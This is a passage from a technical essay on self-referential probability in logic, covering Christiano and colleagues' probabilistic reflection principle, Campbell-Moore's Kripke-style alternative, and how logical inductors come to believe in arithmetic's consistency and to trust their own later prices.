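To see why, suppose some formula True did. By Gödel's self-reference, there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "not True(L)", where True(L) is short for True applied to the code of L. If L is true in M, then True(L) holds in M, so L is false in M. If L is false in M, then True(L) does not hold in M, so L is true in M. Both cases are contradictory. Adding a truth symbol to the language does not help, because the larger language has its own liar sentence.

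The draft describes two common responses. The more popular one is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a richer language, whose sentences in turn need a still richer one. The other is to accept that L is neither true nor false. Christiano and his colleagues object that the second response provides no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that it leaves many useful sentences undefined along with L. They propose a language that describes the probabilities of its own sentences instead of their truth.

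### The probabilistic reflection principle

We start with a theory T, such as PA, and add a symbol Pr to its language. The agent's actual probability assignment is P, a function from sentences to numbers, and Pr is meant to represent P within the language. Coherence alone does not guarantee that Pr matches P. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* points out that a coherent agent could give A probability 1 and still be certain that Pr(A) is not 1.

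Ideally, the agent's beliefs about Pr would match P exactly. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b, we would have

a < P(A) < b if and only if P("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

The sentence λ, now equivalent to "Pr(λ) < 1", rules this out. By the displayed condition, P(λ) < 1 if and only if the agent is certain that Pr(λ) < 1. That certainty means P(λ) = 1, so P(λ) would be below 1 if and only if it was 1.

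The *probabilistic reflection principle* keeps only one direction:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

For example, an agent that gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0.7 must be certain that this probability is strictly between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and so on. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. The bounds a and b may be below 0 or above 1, so the principle also covers claims such as "Pr(A) < b".

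Some early readers of the draft worried that one direction was too little. One asked whether an agent could satisfy the principle trivially by being certain of every claim about Pr. It could not, because "Pr(A) < 0.5" and "Pr(A) > 0.5" contradict each other, and a coherent agent cannot be certain of both. Christiano replied in the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the principle also implies a near-converse:

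if P("a ≤ Pr(A) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(A) ≤ b.

If P(A) were above b, the agent would be certain that Pr(A) is above b, and so would give probability 0 to "a ≤ Pr(A) ≤ b". The same reasoning applies if P(A) is below a. So the agent gives probability 0 to any estimate of P(A) that is wrong by more than an infinitesimal amount. Christiano was content with this precision, noting that programmers also never rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers.

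### A sentence about its own probability

Let G be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1/2".

If P(G) is below 1/2, the agent is certain that Pr(G) is below 1/2. It is therefore certain of G, so P(G) = 1, which contradicts the assumption. If P(G) is above 1/2, the agent is certain that Pr(G) is above 1/2. It therefore rejects G, so P(G) = 0, which is again a contradiction. The only remaining possibility is P(G) = 1/2.

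Since G is equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1/2", the agent also gives probability 1/2 to Pr(G) being below 1/2, and the remaining 1/2 to Pr(G) being 1/2 or more. It is certain that Pr(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501, but it cannot tell whether Pr(G) is below 1/2. If the threshold were 30 per cent instead, the agent would give probability 30 per cent to Pr(G) being slightly below the threshold and 70 per cent to Pr(G) being at or slightly above it.

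Similar sentences can split any belief B that has positive probability. Pick a rational number p between 0 and P(B), and let S be equivalent to "B, and Pr(S) < p". If P(S) were below p, the agent would be certain that Pr(S) < p, so it would give S the same probability as B, which is more than p. If P(S) were above p, the agent would be certain that Pr(S) < p is false, so it would give S probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(S) = p. This splits B into S, with probability p, and "B and not S", with probability P(B) − p.

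A reader of the draft worked out that, under the reflection principle, no single completion of T can have positive weight. We can split a sentence in the completion into two parts of roughly equal probability. The completion contains one of these parts, which we can split again, and so on, so the probabilities shrink towards 0. The earlier mixture of two completions, one with Con(T) and one with not-Con(T), therefore violates the reflection principle.

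### Why such an assignment exists

For any assignment P′, let R(P′) be the set of all sentences "a < Pr(A) < b" that are true when Pr stands for P′. An agent that is certain of every sentence in R(P′) describes P′ correctly to any desired precision. We want an assignment P that gives probability 1 to every sentence in R(P), its own description.

The candidates are the coherent assignments that are certain of T. For each candidate P′, let F(P′) be the set of candidates that are certain of R(P′). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some candidate P belongs to F(P) if three conditions hold.

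1. The set of candidates is non-empty, convex and compact. Convex means that a weighted average of two candidates is a candidate. Compact means, roughly, that every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges to a candidate.

2. Each set F(P′) is non-empty and convex. It is non-empty because the axioms of T do not mention Pr, so they cannot conflict with any description of it. It is convex because if two agents are certain of R(P′), so is their average.

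3. The relation "P describes P′" survives limits. Suppose that P₁ describes P′₁, P₂ describes P′₂, and so on, and that the two sequences converge to P and P′. If P′(A) is strictly between a and b, then from some point on P′ₙ(A) is too. From that point on, Pₙ gives probability 1 to "a < Pr(A) < b", and so does the limit P.

The last condition depends on the strict inequalities. A reader suggested replacing "<" with "≤" throughout, and Christiano replied that the group had tried this without success. The sentence G shows that this change is impossible. An agent with P(G) = 1/2 would have to be certain that Pr(G) is at least 1/2, so it would assign G probability 0. The other values of P(G) fail as before.

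The proof gives no method for finding P, and there can be more than one. Consider a sentence H equivalent to "Pr(H) > 1/2". The proof still works if we admit only candidates with P(H) = 1, because any agent that describes such a candidate is certain that Pr(H) is above 1/2 and hence certain of H. It also works if we admit only candidates with P(H) = 0. The principle therefore allows one self-describing agent to be certain of H and another to be certain that H is false.

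### What the principle implies about consistency

The theorem requires T to be consistent, contain enough arithmetic for coding, and make no mention of Pr. If PA is sound, both PA + Con(PA) and PA + not-Con(PA) meet these requirements. The theorem therefore gives two self-describing agents that are certain of the axioms of PA, one also certain that PA is consistent and the other certain that it is inconsistent.

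We cannot get an agent that is 99 per cent sure of Con(PA) by averaging these two. The first assigns probability 1 to the claim that Pr(Con(PA)) is above 0.995, so the 99:1 average would assign that claim 0.99. But the average also assigns 0.99 to Con(PA) itself, so the principle requires it to assign probability 1 to the claim that Pr(Con(PA)) is below 0.995.

The existence proof avoids this if we admit only candidates that are certain of PA and give Con(PA) a probability of 0.99. These candidates still form a non-empty, convex and compact set. For any candidate P′, R(P′) is compatible with both PA + Con(PA) and PA + not-Con(PA). We can therefore take two coherent assignments that are certain of R(P′), one also certain of PA + Con(PA) and the other of PA + not-Con(PA), and average them in the ratio 99:1. The average is also certain of R(P′). By Kakutani's theorem, some coherent assignment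 obeys the reflection principle, is certain of PA and gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.99. The same argument works for every number from 0 to 1, so the principle does not determine the probability of Con(PA).

Christiano wrote in the discussion of the draft that the probability of "axioms inconsistent" is above 0 in his formalism. This holds for some assignments, such as any that give a positive probability to every sentence that does not contain Pr and that T does not refute. It does not follow from the principle, because one may take T + Con(T) as the background theory if T is sound. One may even take the set of all true arithmetical sentences, since the proof works even if no program lists T. The agent is then certain of Con(T) for every consistent T.

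One reader noticed that a background theory without Pr leaves out some axioms, such as PA's induction axioms for formulas that contain Pr. The reader proposed allowing such axioms as long as they are compatible with R(P′) for every coherent P′, and Christiano agreed that this looked workable. The induction axioms pass this test because any finite part of R(P′) restricts Pr for only finitely many sentences. An arithmetical formula can define a function that meets those restrictions, and induction holds for anything an arithmetical formula defines. A probability assignment can therefore still give Con(PA) a probability below 1 when these axioms are included.

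### Every bound separately, but not all of them at once

Let Z be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "Pr(Z) ≤ 0". If P(Z) were positive, the agent would be certain that Pr(Z) is positive, and it would reject Z. So P(Z) = 0, and the agent is certain that Z is false and therefore that Pr(Z) is positive. By the reflection principle, it is also certain that Pr(Z) is below 1/n for every ordinary number n.

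These certainties do not contradict one another, because any finite number of them can hold together. Any model in which they all hold must be nonstandard, because it contains a positive number smaller than every ordinary fraction 1/n. The agent assigns all its probability to such models.

The agent cannot combine the bounds into the single sentence "for every n above 0, Pr(Z) < 1/n". T proves that every positive number is larger than 1/n for some n, so an agent that is certain that Pr(Z) is positive must give this sentence probability 0, even though every finite conjunction of its instances has probability 1. The Gaifman condition requires the sentence's probability to equal the limit of the probabilities of these conjunctions, so no assignment that obeys the reflection principle can satisfy the condition for sentences about Pr. An agent that is certain of PA and 99 per cent sure of Con(PA)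 also violates the Gaifman condition, but unlike a self-describing agent, it could stop doing so by accepting more sentences of arithmetic.

The same kind of obstacle prevents the agent from believing that it obeys the principle. By the principle, P(λ) = 1, since any lower value would make the agent certain that Pr(λ) is below 1, and hence certain of λ. The agent is therefore certain that Pr(λ) < 1. Suppose that it also believed the corresponding instance of its own principle:

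if Pr(λ) < 1, then Pr("Pr(λ) < 1") = 1.

If an agent believes that Pr gives equivalent sentences the same probability, it can conclude that Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts λ. So it must give probability 0 to the claim that Pr is coherent and always obeys the principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a more general result. The agent therefore cannot improve its reasoning about itself by giving its own principle a small positive probability and repeatedly conditioning on it, as had been hoped.

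The gap between instances and general claims also affects plans. In the *procrastination paradox*, each agent in an endless sequence can press a button or leave it to a later agent, and each presses only if it is not certain that a later one will. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult an oracle based on Christiano's logic. The oracle's answers may include both that some agent will eventually press the button and that no particular agent will, and then nobody presses it. A somewhat different proof shows that the logic itself also fails in the procrastination paradox.

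### How much the result achieved

One reader suspected that the theorem was trivial and had only moved the problem into a metalanguage, since nothing made P definable in the language itself. The theorem was trivial as printed, because a missing prime mark restricted the principle to sentences without Pr, and an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would have satisfied it. The proof covered the larger language, where G rules out such assignments, and Christiano corrected the statement. The correction did not make P definable, and he later asked whether a self-describing assignment could be definable.

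*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* presents a limit-computable assignment P that describes its own probabilities, which its author found with Sam Eisenstat. Here Pr is shorthand for the formula that defines P, rather than a new symbol, so T may prove things about Pr that could conflict with the reflection principle. The procedure that defines P therefore starts by searching for a proof from T that its outputs will not match some finite pattern. If it finds one, it produces outputs that match the pattern. T could then prove that the outputs match, contradicting its own theorem. So if T is consistent, it cannot rule out any finite pattern, and the procedure goes on to construct a self-describing assignment.

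The procedure needs an oracle that can tell which programs halt, so an ordinary program can produce only a sequence of guesses that converges to P. No coherent assignment that is certain of PA is computable, so this is about the best possible. The result does not conflict with Tarski's theorem, because P need not be certain of every arithmetical truth. Its drawback is that T proves hardly anything about the assignment. A commenter on the post was not troubled by this, because an agent could still learn about its own probabilities by observing them.

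A self-describing agent can also make poor choices. Let G₁ be equivalent to "Pr(G₁) < 0.1", so that P(G₁) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G₁ is false and nothing if it is true, while option B pays 5. A seems to be worth 9, but one reader described an agent that obeys the principle and takes B. The agent is certain that it will take B, so Pr("I take A") is smaller than every ordinary fraction. To evaluate A, the agent divides Pr("G₁ is true and I take A") by Pr("I take A"). The principle does not constrain the ratio of two such small numbers, so the result can exceed one half, which makes A look worse than B. A second participant had run into similar problems and thought it would be difficult to require more, since the agent would have to coherently imagine a world in which it takes A.

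MIRI announced the framework as apparently the first definition of truth "expressive enough for use in reflective reasoning", and *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* called it a possible "fundamental triumph" over Tarski's theorem. MIRI also warned that Löb's obstacle to self-modification remained, and that overcoming it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of an agent that uses it. Calling the framework a definition of truth is too strong, because P can assign probability 1 to false sentences. An agent with PA + not-Con(PA) as its background theory assigns probability 1 to the claim that PA is inconsistent. Every self-describing agent also assigns probability 1 to λ, which is false if Pr really stands for P. The theorem does show that a language can contain an almost exact description of a coherent probability assignment to its own sentences, which had not been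 obvious.

### Campbell-Moore's alternative

One can also keep exact self-description and give up single-number probabilities. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, motivates the subject with Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her only if she lacks confidence. She is a poor actor, so she will be promoted if and only if her confidence in getting the promotion is below 1/2. The sentence "I will be promoted" behaves like G. An agent that obeys the reflection principle would give it probability 1/2 and be unsure on which side of 1/2 its confidence lies. But anyone who knew that Alice's confidence was exactly 1/2 could tell that she would not be promoted.

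Campbell-Moore adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. The construction starts with a collection of possible worlds and a weight for each, and first settles the sentences that do not mention probability. It then uses their probabilities to settle some sentences about probability, uses those to settle more, and continues until nothing changes. A sentence like G is never settled. The construction gives it a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* describes cases where this range is everything from 0 to 1.

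Some laws of logic and probability fail for this assignment. For the liar sentence L, even "L or not L" does not get probability 1, so the assignment is not coherent. But the agent can know its own probabilities exactly wherever they are settled. The usual statement of this, "if P(A) = x, then P('P(A) = x') = 1", leads to a contradiction in ordinary probability theory. Campbell-Moore instead uses a truth predicate to say that if it is true that A has a particular probability, then the agent is certain that it does, which imposes no requirement on unsettled sentences.

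Campbell-Moore develops two other versions. One represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. The other keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but revises the interpretation of Pr through infinitely many stages, and it is hard to single out any stage as the correct one.

Michael Caie questions whether agents like Alice should be coherent. He proposes that an agent should judge probabilities by how accurate they would be if it adopted them. If Alice gives her promotion a probability of 1/2, she will not get it, so the most accurate probability for "I will not be promoted" is 1. When inaccuracy is measured by squared error, 1/2 and 1 are the most accurate pair she can adopt, although they add up to more than 1. Campbell-Moore shows that the proposal can even require negative probabilities, and rejects it in favor of the view that Alice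 should evaluate the probabilities she might adopt using her current ones.

In the Kripke-style theory, if every possible world contains only the ordinary numbers, the first stage settles Con(PA), because the sentence does not mention probability. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) then gets probability 1. Campbell-Moore's axioms use the *ω-rule* to capture this semantics. The rule lets one infer "for all n, A(n)" from the infinitely many premises A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. With it, one can derive Con(PA) from calculations that each show that a particular number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. No program can carry out this derivation, because it would first have to finish infinitely many calculations.

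## Logical induction: learning to trust arithmetic without becoming certain of its consistency

The coherent agents discussed so far are certain of every theorem of PA from the start, and no program can compute their probabilities. A logical inductor is a program that revises its probabilities each day as a theorem prover works through the consequences of PA, and on any given day these probabilities may be incoherent. Its probability that PA is million-consistent can start below 1 and rise most of the way to 1 before anyone has finished the search for a contradiction.

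Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that a bookmaker can take money from anyone who breaks them. This standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited computing power. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit Ellery Eells with observing that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not in order to take the reasoner's money. Logical induction uses a weaker standard, which Yuan explains as requiring that a bookmaker with limited computing power cannot win arbitrarily large amounts without also risking arbitrarily large amounts.

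### Prices, traders and exploitation

*Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices. On day n, the market sets a price Pₙ(A) between 0 and 1 for each sentence A. Anyone may buy or sell shares in A at that price, and a share is worth one dollar if A is true and nothing if A is false.

The deductive process supplies a finite list of proved sentences each day and never withdraws any. For PA, the list on day n could consist of all theorems with proofs of at most n symbols.

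A *trader* is a strategy that determines how many shares to buy or sell each day, given the prices up to and including that day. It must be *efficiently computable*, meaning that a program can write down the strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The number of shares must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may not switch abruptly from buying a full share to selling one when the price reaches 0.5, but it may buy less and less as the price approaches 0.5.

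We value shares in unsettled sentences using *worlds*, each of which labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not". A world is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence on that day's list true. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

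Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.5 forever. A trader could buy one share a day, risking a few dollars until the theorem appeared on the list and gaining 50 cents a day in every plausible world from then on.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. If Con(PA) cost 20 cents and not-Con(PA) cost 30 cents, one share of each would cost 50 cents in total. Every world makes exactly one of the two sentences true, so the pair is worth one dollar in every world. A trader that could repeat this purchase forever would exploit the market, so the two prices must eventually add up to about one dollar.

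A program can compute prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. It lists all the efficiently computable traders, limits each one's losses with a budget, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large one could too. On day n, the program searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, so its total gain never reaches one dollar. Because the traders' strategies are continuous, such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's theorem generalises. A commenter on Yuan's article points out that the large trader is computable but not efficiently so, which is why it can take account of all the others.

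The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the sentence low and selling it high. The limiting prices, written P∞, form a coherent probability assignment that gives every theorem of PA probability 1.

### Learning that PA has no short contradictions

Assume from here on that PA is sound. *Logical Induction* contains three results about what an inductor over PA comes to believe about consistency.

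| Sentence | Its price on day n | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| PA is f(n)-consistent | tends to 1 | f is any computable function |
| Tₙ is consistent | tends to 0 | T₁, T₂, … are all inconsistent, and a program can name Tₙ efficiently |
| Con(PA) | tends to a number strictly between 0 and 1 | none beyond the soundness of PA |

The results about PA's f(n)-consistency and about inconsistent theories both follow from a theorem called *provability induction*. Let A₁, A₂, … be theorems of PA, and suppose a program can write down Aₙ efficiently. Then Pₙ(Aₙ) tends to 1, even if the proof of Aₙ appears on the list long after day n.

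To see why, suppose that Pₙ(Aₙ) were below 0.99 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait until the theorem appeared on the list, and then buy another. It would never risk more than a dollar at a time and would earn at least a cent on each purchase. The paper compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

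Let f be a computable function that grows very fast, such as a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one before. The sentence "PA is f(n)-consistent" is short, because it contains a program for f and the number n, not the value of f(n). Each such sentence is a theorem, since PA is consistent and proves the result of any finite search. By provability induction, the probability that the logical inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n tends to 1, although nobody could carry out the search. The same argument works for ZFC, if ZFC is consistent, because PA also proves the result of any finite search through proofs from ZFC.

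*Logical Induction* acknowledges that this result is unimpressive by itself. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would do just as well. But it would trust an inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction, whereas a logical inductor can recognise a pattern of inconsistency much sooner.

For example, take a list of programs p₁, p₂, … that all halt, but only after longer and longer runs. Let Tₙ be PA together with the false axiom "pₙ never halts". Each Tₙ is inconsistent because PA can prove that pₙ halts by reproducing its run. PA also proves that Tₙ is inconsistent, since it can verify the derivation of a contradiction once it is written out. By provability induction, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "Tₙ is inconsistent" on day n tends to 1, however long the shortest contradictions are.

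The guarantee holds only if every theory on the list is inconsistent. If some of the programs never halt, the corresponding theories are consistent, and anyone who could always tell the consistent theories from the inconsistent ones could solve the halting problem.

### The trader who buys at 1/2, 1/4 and so on

Con(PA) is not a theorem of PA, so provability induction does not apply to it, but *non-dogmatism* does. Under non-dogmatism, P∞(A) is below 1 if PA does not prove A, and above 0 if PA does not refute A.

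To prove this for Con(PA), suppose that the price of not-Con(PA) tended to 0. A trader with one dollar buys one share of not-Con(PA) when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. The k-th share costs at most 2⁻ᵏ dollars, so the trader spends at most one dollar in total and can lose no more than that in any world.

If the price tends to 0, the trader buys an unlimited number of shares. PA never refutes not-Con(PA), so on every day some plausible world makes that sentence true, and each share is worth a dollar in that world. The trader's net worth there is at least 19 dollars after twenty purchases and at least 999 after a thousand. The trader would therefore exploit the market, so the price of not-Con(PA) cannot tend to 0, and the limiting price of Con(PA) is below 1. Since PA does not refute Con(PA) either, the same strategy applied to Con(PA) shows that its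 limiting price is above 0.

The strategy as described is not continuous, because the trader buys a whole share at once when the price crosses a threshold. In the full proof, the trader buys the k-th share gradually as the price falls from 2⁻ᵏ to half of that.

The trader becomes rich only in worlds where PA has a contradiction of nonstandard length, so it would lose its money if we valued shares by what is true of the ordinary numbers. The inductor's permanent doubt about Con(PA) therefore comes from the definition of exploitation, which counts gains in every world that the deductive process has not yet excluded. This definition is reasonable for a reasoner whose only evidence is a list of theorems, because no theorem of PA excludes the worlds where the trader becomes rich.

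*Logical Induction* states its claim about the limiting price of consistency slightly too generally, for every consistent theory that can represent computations. PA + not-Con(PA) is a counterexample because it is such a theory but refutes its own consistency. An inductor over this theory therefore gives the theory's consistency a limiting price of 0, although the inductor still learns that no contradiction can be proved within f(n) symbols.

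### How large the doubt is

Non-dogmatism does not say how far the limiting price of Con(PA) is from 1. A sharper theorem gives a bound in terms of description length. Let κ(A) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print A. There is a positive constant C such that

P∞(A) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(A)) if PA does not refute A, and

P∞(A) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(A)) if PA does not prove A.

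So a sentence with a short description cannot have a limiting price extremely close to 0 or 1 unless PA settles it. But the theorem does not specify C, and the bound would be weak even if C were 1. If describing Con(PA) takes 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees only that its limiting price is below 1 by at least about C · 10⁻³⁰¹. A price of 0.99 satisfies this bound, and so does a price with hundreds of nines after the decimal point.

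The prices on particular days are even less informative. If we replace all of an inductor's prices on day 23 with 0, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from finitely many days of bad prices. The price of Con(PA) may therefore be exactly 0 or 1 on some days, although its limit must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Non-dogmatism also makes it impossible to know in advance how quickly an inductor will learn. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence A and every tolerance e, a deadline after which the price of A would stay above 1 − e if A were a theorem. We could then search in parallel for a proof of A and for a tolerance e with a day after its deadline on which the price of A is 1 − e or less. If A is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If A is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second succeeds for a small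 enough e. We could therefore decide which sentences PA proves, but no program can do this.

The guarantees about consistency also don't specify when they take effect. They ensure that the price of "PA is f(n)-consistent" is above 0.99 from some day onwards, but that day might be too late to be of any use.

### Infinitely many axioms

An inductor over PA becomes certain of PA's axioms because the deductive process supplies them. We can also start with an inductor over pure logic whose language contains the membership symbol ∈, with no axioms about it, and ask what probability it assigns to the axioms of ZFC.

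Non-dogmatism keeps the limiting probability of each axiom above 0, but the probability that they all hold could still be 0. Every logical inductor avoids this because it is also uniformly non-dogmatic. If a program can list the axioms of a theory that is consistent with the inductor's own, the limiting probability of "the first k axioms all hold" stays above the same positive number for every k.

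A variant of the trader with one dollar shows why. Suppose these limiting probabilities tended to 0 for ZFC. The trader searches longer and longer conjunctions of axioms until it finds one that costs less than 1/2, and buys a share. It then does the same with 1/4, and so on. If ZFC is consistent, then on every day some plausible world makes all the axioms true, and each of the trader's shares is worth a dollar in that world.

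Logical induction resembles Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which combines all computable hypotheses about a sequence of bits and gives more weight to simpler ones. One could encode a complete theory as such a sequence, with one bit for the truth value of each sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Solomonoff's predictor gives probability 0 to the completions of PA, whereas a logical inductor gives them positive probability. Solomonoff's predictor therefore cannot learn arithmetic by conditioning on one more axiom each day, because it would be dividing by probabilities that tend to 0.

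However, assigning a theory positive probability does not imply much confidence in it. The inductor over pure logic assigns positive probability to both PA + Con(PA) and PA + not-Con(PA), since both are consistent and a program can list the axioms of each.

### Supposing that PA is inconsistent

To condition an inductor on a sentence B, we replace the price of each sentence A with Pₙ(A and B) / Pₙ(B). Early prices can be so incoherent that this ratio exceeds 1. For example, if the price on day 17 were 0.12 for "A and B" and 0.01 for B, the ratio would be 12. *Logical Induction* therefore caps the ratio at 1 and proves that the result is a logical inductor over the original theory with B added as an axiom.

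This also works for a list of axioms if we add one more to the condition each day. If we condition an inductor over pure logic on the axioms of PA in this way, it becomes an inductor over PA. So its certainty about the axioms can be a supposition we impose on a reasoner that initially gave them a probability well below 1.

Conditioning a logical inductor over PA on not-Con(PA) gives a logical inductor over PA + not-Con(PA). The probability it assigns to PA being inconsistent tends to 1. But PA is consistent, so for any computable function f, "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" is still a theorem for every n, and the probability assigned to it on day n also tends to 1. This holds whether f(n) is a million or a tower of n tens.

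The numbers show how both beliefs can hold. Suppose that on some day n the original inductor gives not-Con(PA) a price of 0.01, and gives 0.0001 to the claim that PA has a contradiction of at most f(n) symbols. A contradiction of limited length is still a contradiction, so this claim implies not-Con(PA). If the prices respect the implication, the claim's probability given not-Con(PA) is

0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01.

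As n grows, the numerator tends to 0, but by non-dogmatism the denominator, the price of not-Con(PA), does not, so the ratio tends to 0. If the denominator also tended to 0, the ratio might not, which is one reason why *Logical Induction* presents lasting doubt about Con(PA) as an advantage.

The same calculation shows that the inductor eventually learns almost nothing about Con(PA) from a failed search for a contradiction. At first, it may resemble the realistic doubter described earlier, whose confidence in Con(PA) rises when a search finds no contradiction. But the price of "PA is f(n)-consistent" tends to 1, so on later days the inductor already expects a search of that length to fail, and conditioning on the failure hardly changes the price of Con(PA). Searches could therefore remove the inductor's early doubts but not the doubt that remains.

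### Trust in computations and trust in axioms

*Logical Induction* raises and accepts the objection that its results concern computations that search for contradictions in PA, not the axioms of PA. These searches are a special case of a more general theorem about programs that run forever. For any such program, the price on day n of "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, even if PA cannot prove that the program never halts. The inductor therefore learns about PA what it learns about any other endless computation, which is not to expect a result soon.

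The objection limits what we can conclude about the axioms. The inductor becomes certain of them because the deductive process supplies them, and it would become equally certain of the axioms of PA + not-Con(PA) if it received those. It also has no access to what the sentences mean. The paper points out that we could number all the basic sentences and give the inductor only facts such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". Its beliefs about arithmetic would have to come entirely from patterns in such facts, so it is hardly surprising that it does not single out the ordinary numbers.

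Provability induction does, however, give the inductor a useful kind of trust in PA's proofs. Let Aₙ be the sentence "action n is safe", and consider

if PA proves Aₙ in at most f(n) symbols, then Aₙ.

Each of these sentences is a theorem of PA, but an agent that acts only on proofs gains little from them, because proving one would require doing its successor's search. A logical inductor can be nearly certain of them without doing the search, since their prices on day n tend to 1.

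The unlimited version, "if PA proves A, then A", behaves like Con(PA). By Löb's theorem, PA proves this conditional only if it proves A. If PA does not prove A, non-dogmatism keeps the conditional's limiting probability below 1.

### Prices of sentences about prices

Since the inductor is a program, sentences in the language of PA can describe its prices, and shares in those sentences can be traded too. Suppose a program can efficiently write down a list of sentences A₁, A₂, and so on. If Pₙ(Aₙ) is between 0.6 and 0.7 and not too close to either end, the price on day n of the sentence "Pₙ(Aₙ) is between 0.6 and 0.7" tends to 1. If Pₙ(Aₙ) is outside that range and not too close to either end, the price tends to 0. The distance that counts as too close shrinks to 0 as n grows. This resembles the probabilistic reflection principle, but here a program computes the probabilities, and the prices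 it assigns to sentences about them may be inaccurate at first.

Self-referential sentences still cause trouble. Let Xₙ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "the price of Xₙ on day n is below 0.8". Traders should buy if the price is below 0.8, because a share is then worth a dollar, and sell if it is 0.8 or more, because a share is then worth nothing. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.8 would trade at every price.

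Requiring each trader's trades to vary continuously with the price removes the problem, because a trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must then do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders respond to prices with only limited precision, since a small enough change in the price hardly affects what they do. The price of Xₙ on day n tends to 0.8, eventually coming so close that no efficiently computable trader can profit by guessing which side of 0.8 it is on.

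A self-describing agent of the kind Christiano and his colleagues constructed can never find out whether its probability for the corresponding sentence is above or below the threshold. In logical induction the doubt is temporary, because after day n anyone with enough computing power can settle Xₙ by calculating that day's price exactly and checking whether it was below 0.8. The running proportion of these sentences that turn out true returns arbitrarily close to 80 per cent infinitely often.

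### Trusting tomorrow's prices

An inductor also learns to trust itself, which is different from learning to trust PA's finite searches. It expects its later prices to be better informed than its current ones. One result is that today's price of a sentence is approximately its expected price tomorrow. A price of 0.5 today is compatible with equal chances of 0.9 and 0.1 tomorrow, but not with an expected price of 0.9.

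The main self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor believes today on the assumption that a later price will be high. Let p be a probability, such as 0.8, and let d be a small positive number. Define S as a soft version of "tomorrow's price of A exceeds p". It is 0 if tomorrow's price is p or less, 1 if it is p + d or more, and rises in a straight line in between. Write E for the inductor's expectation today, and count A as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that

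E(A · S) ≥ p · E(S), up to an error that tends to 0.

Here A is the n-th sentence on a list that a program can generate efficiently, n is today's date, and the error shrinks as n grows. The width d may shrink as well. "Tomorrow" can be any later day f(n), if a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).

Suppose the inductor gives A a price of 0.3 today and E(S) is 0.1, so the inductor assigns roughly a one in ten chance to tomorrow's price exceeding 0.8. Then E(A · S) must be at least about 0.08. Dividing by E(S) shows that today's conditional probability of A, given that tomorrow's price exceeds 0.8, is at least about 0.8, although the unconditional price is 0.3. The division is informative only if E(S) is much larger than the error, so the theorem guarantees little about high prices to which the inductor assigns very low probability.

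The theorem also limits the probability that the inductor can assign to a large change in its own prices. If A's price is 0.2 today, E(A · S) is at most about 0.2, so E(S) is at most about 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

The soft threshold is necessary. Let A be equivalent to "tomorrow's price of A is below 0.8". If tomorrow's price is 0.8 or more, A is false, so the inductor should give A a probability of 0, not 0.8, conditional on such a price. A sharp threshold would therefore make the theorem false here, just as van Fraassen's rule of exact deference leads to trouble with λ. With the soft threshold, A · S is always 0, so the theorem requires E(S) to tend to 0. This is possible because the inductor expects tomorrow's price to be so close to 0.8 that S will be at or near 0.

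This goes some way towards the trust that Christiano asked about, without a proof that the later beliefs are correct. But the trust is in the inductor's own later prices, which could still be wrong. An inductor over PA + not-Con(PA) also satisfies the theorem, although it is becoming certain of a false sentence.

### Trust in the limiting prices

Any later day that a program can name is still a finite distance away. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether an inductor could also trust the prices it would reach after thinking forever. He wanted a logical inductor over PA that meets two conditions for every sentence A:

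1. PA proves that the limiting price P∞(A) exists and is between 0 and 1.
2. Today's expectation of P∞(A) gets arbitrarily close to today's price of A as the days pass.

The standard construction does not guarantee even condition 1, because the proof that prices converge assumes that the deductive process never contradicts itself. For an inductor over PA, this means assuming that PA is consistent.

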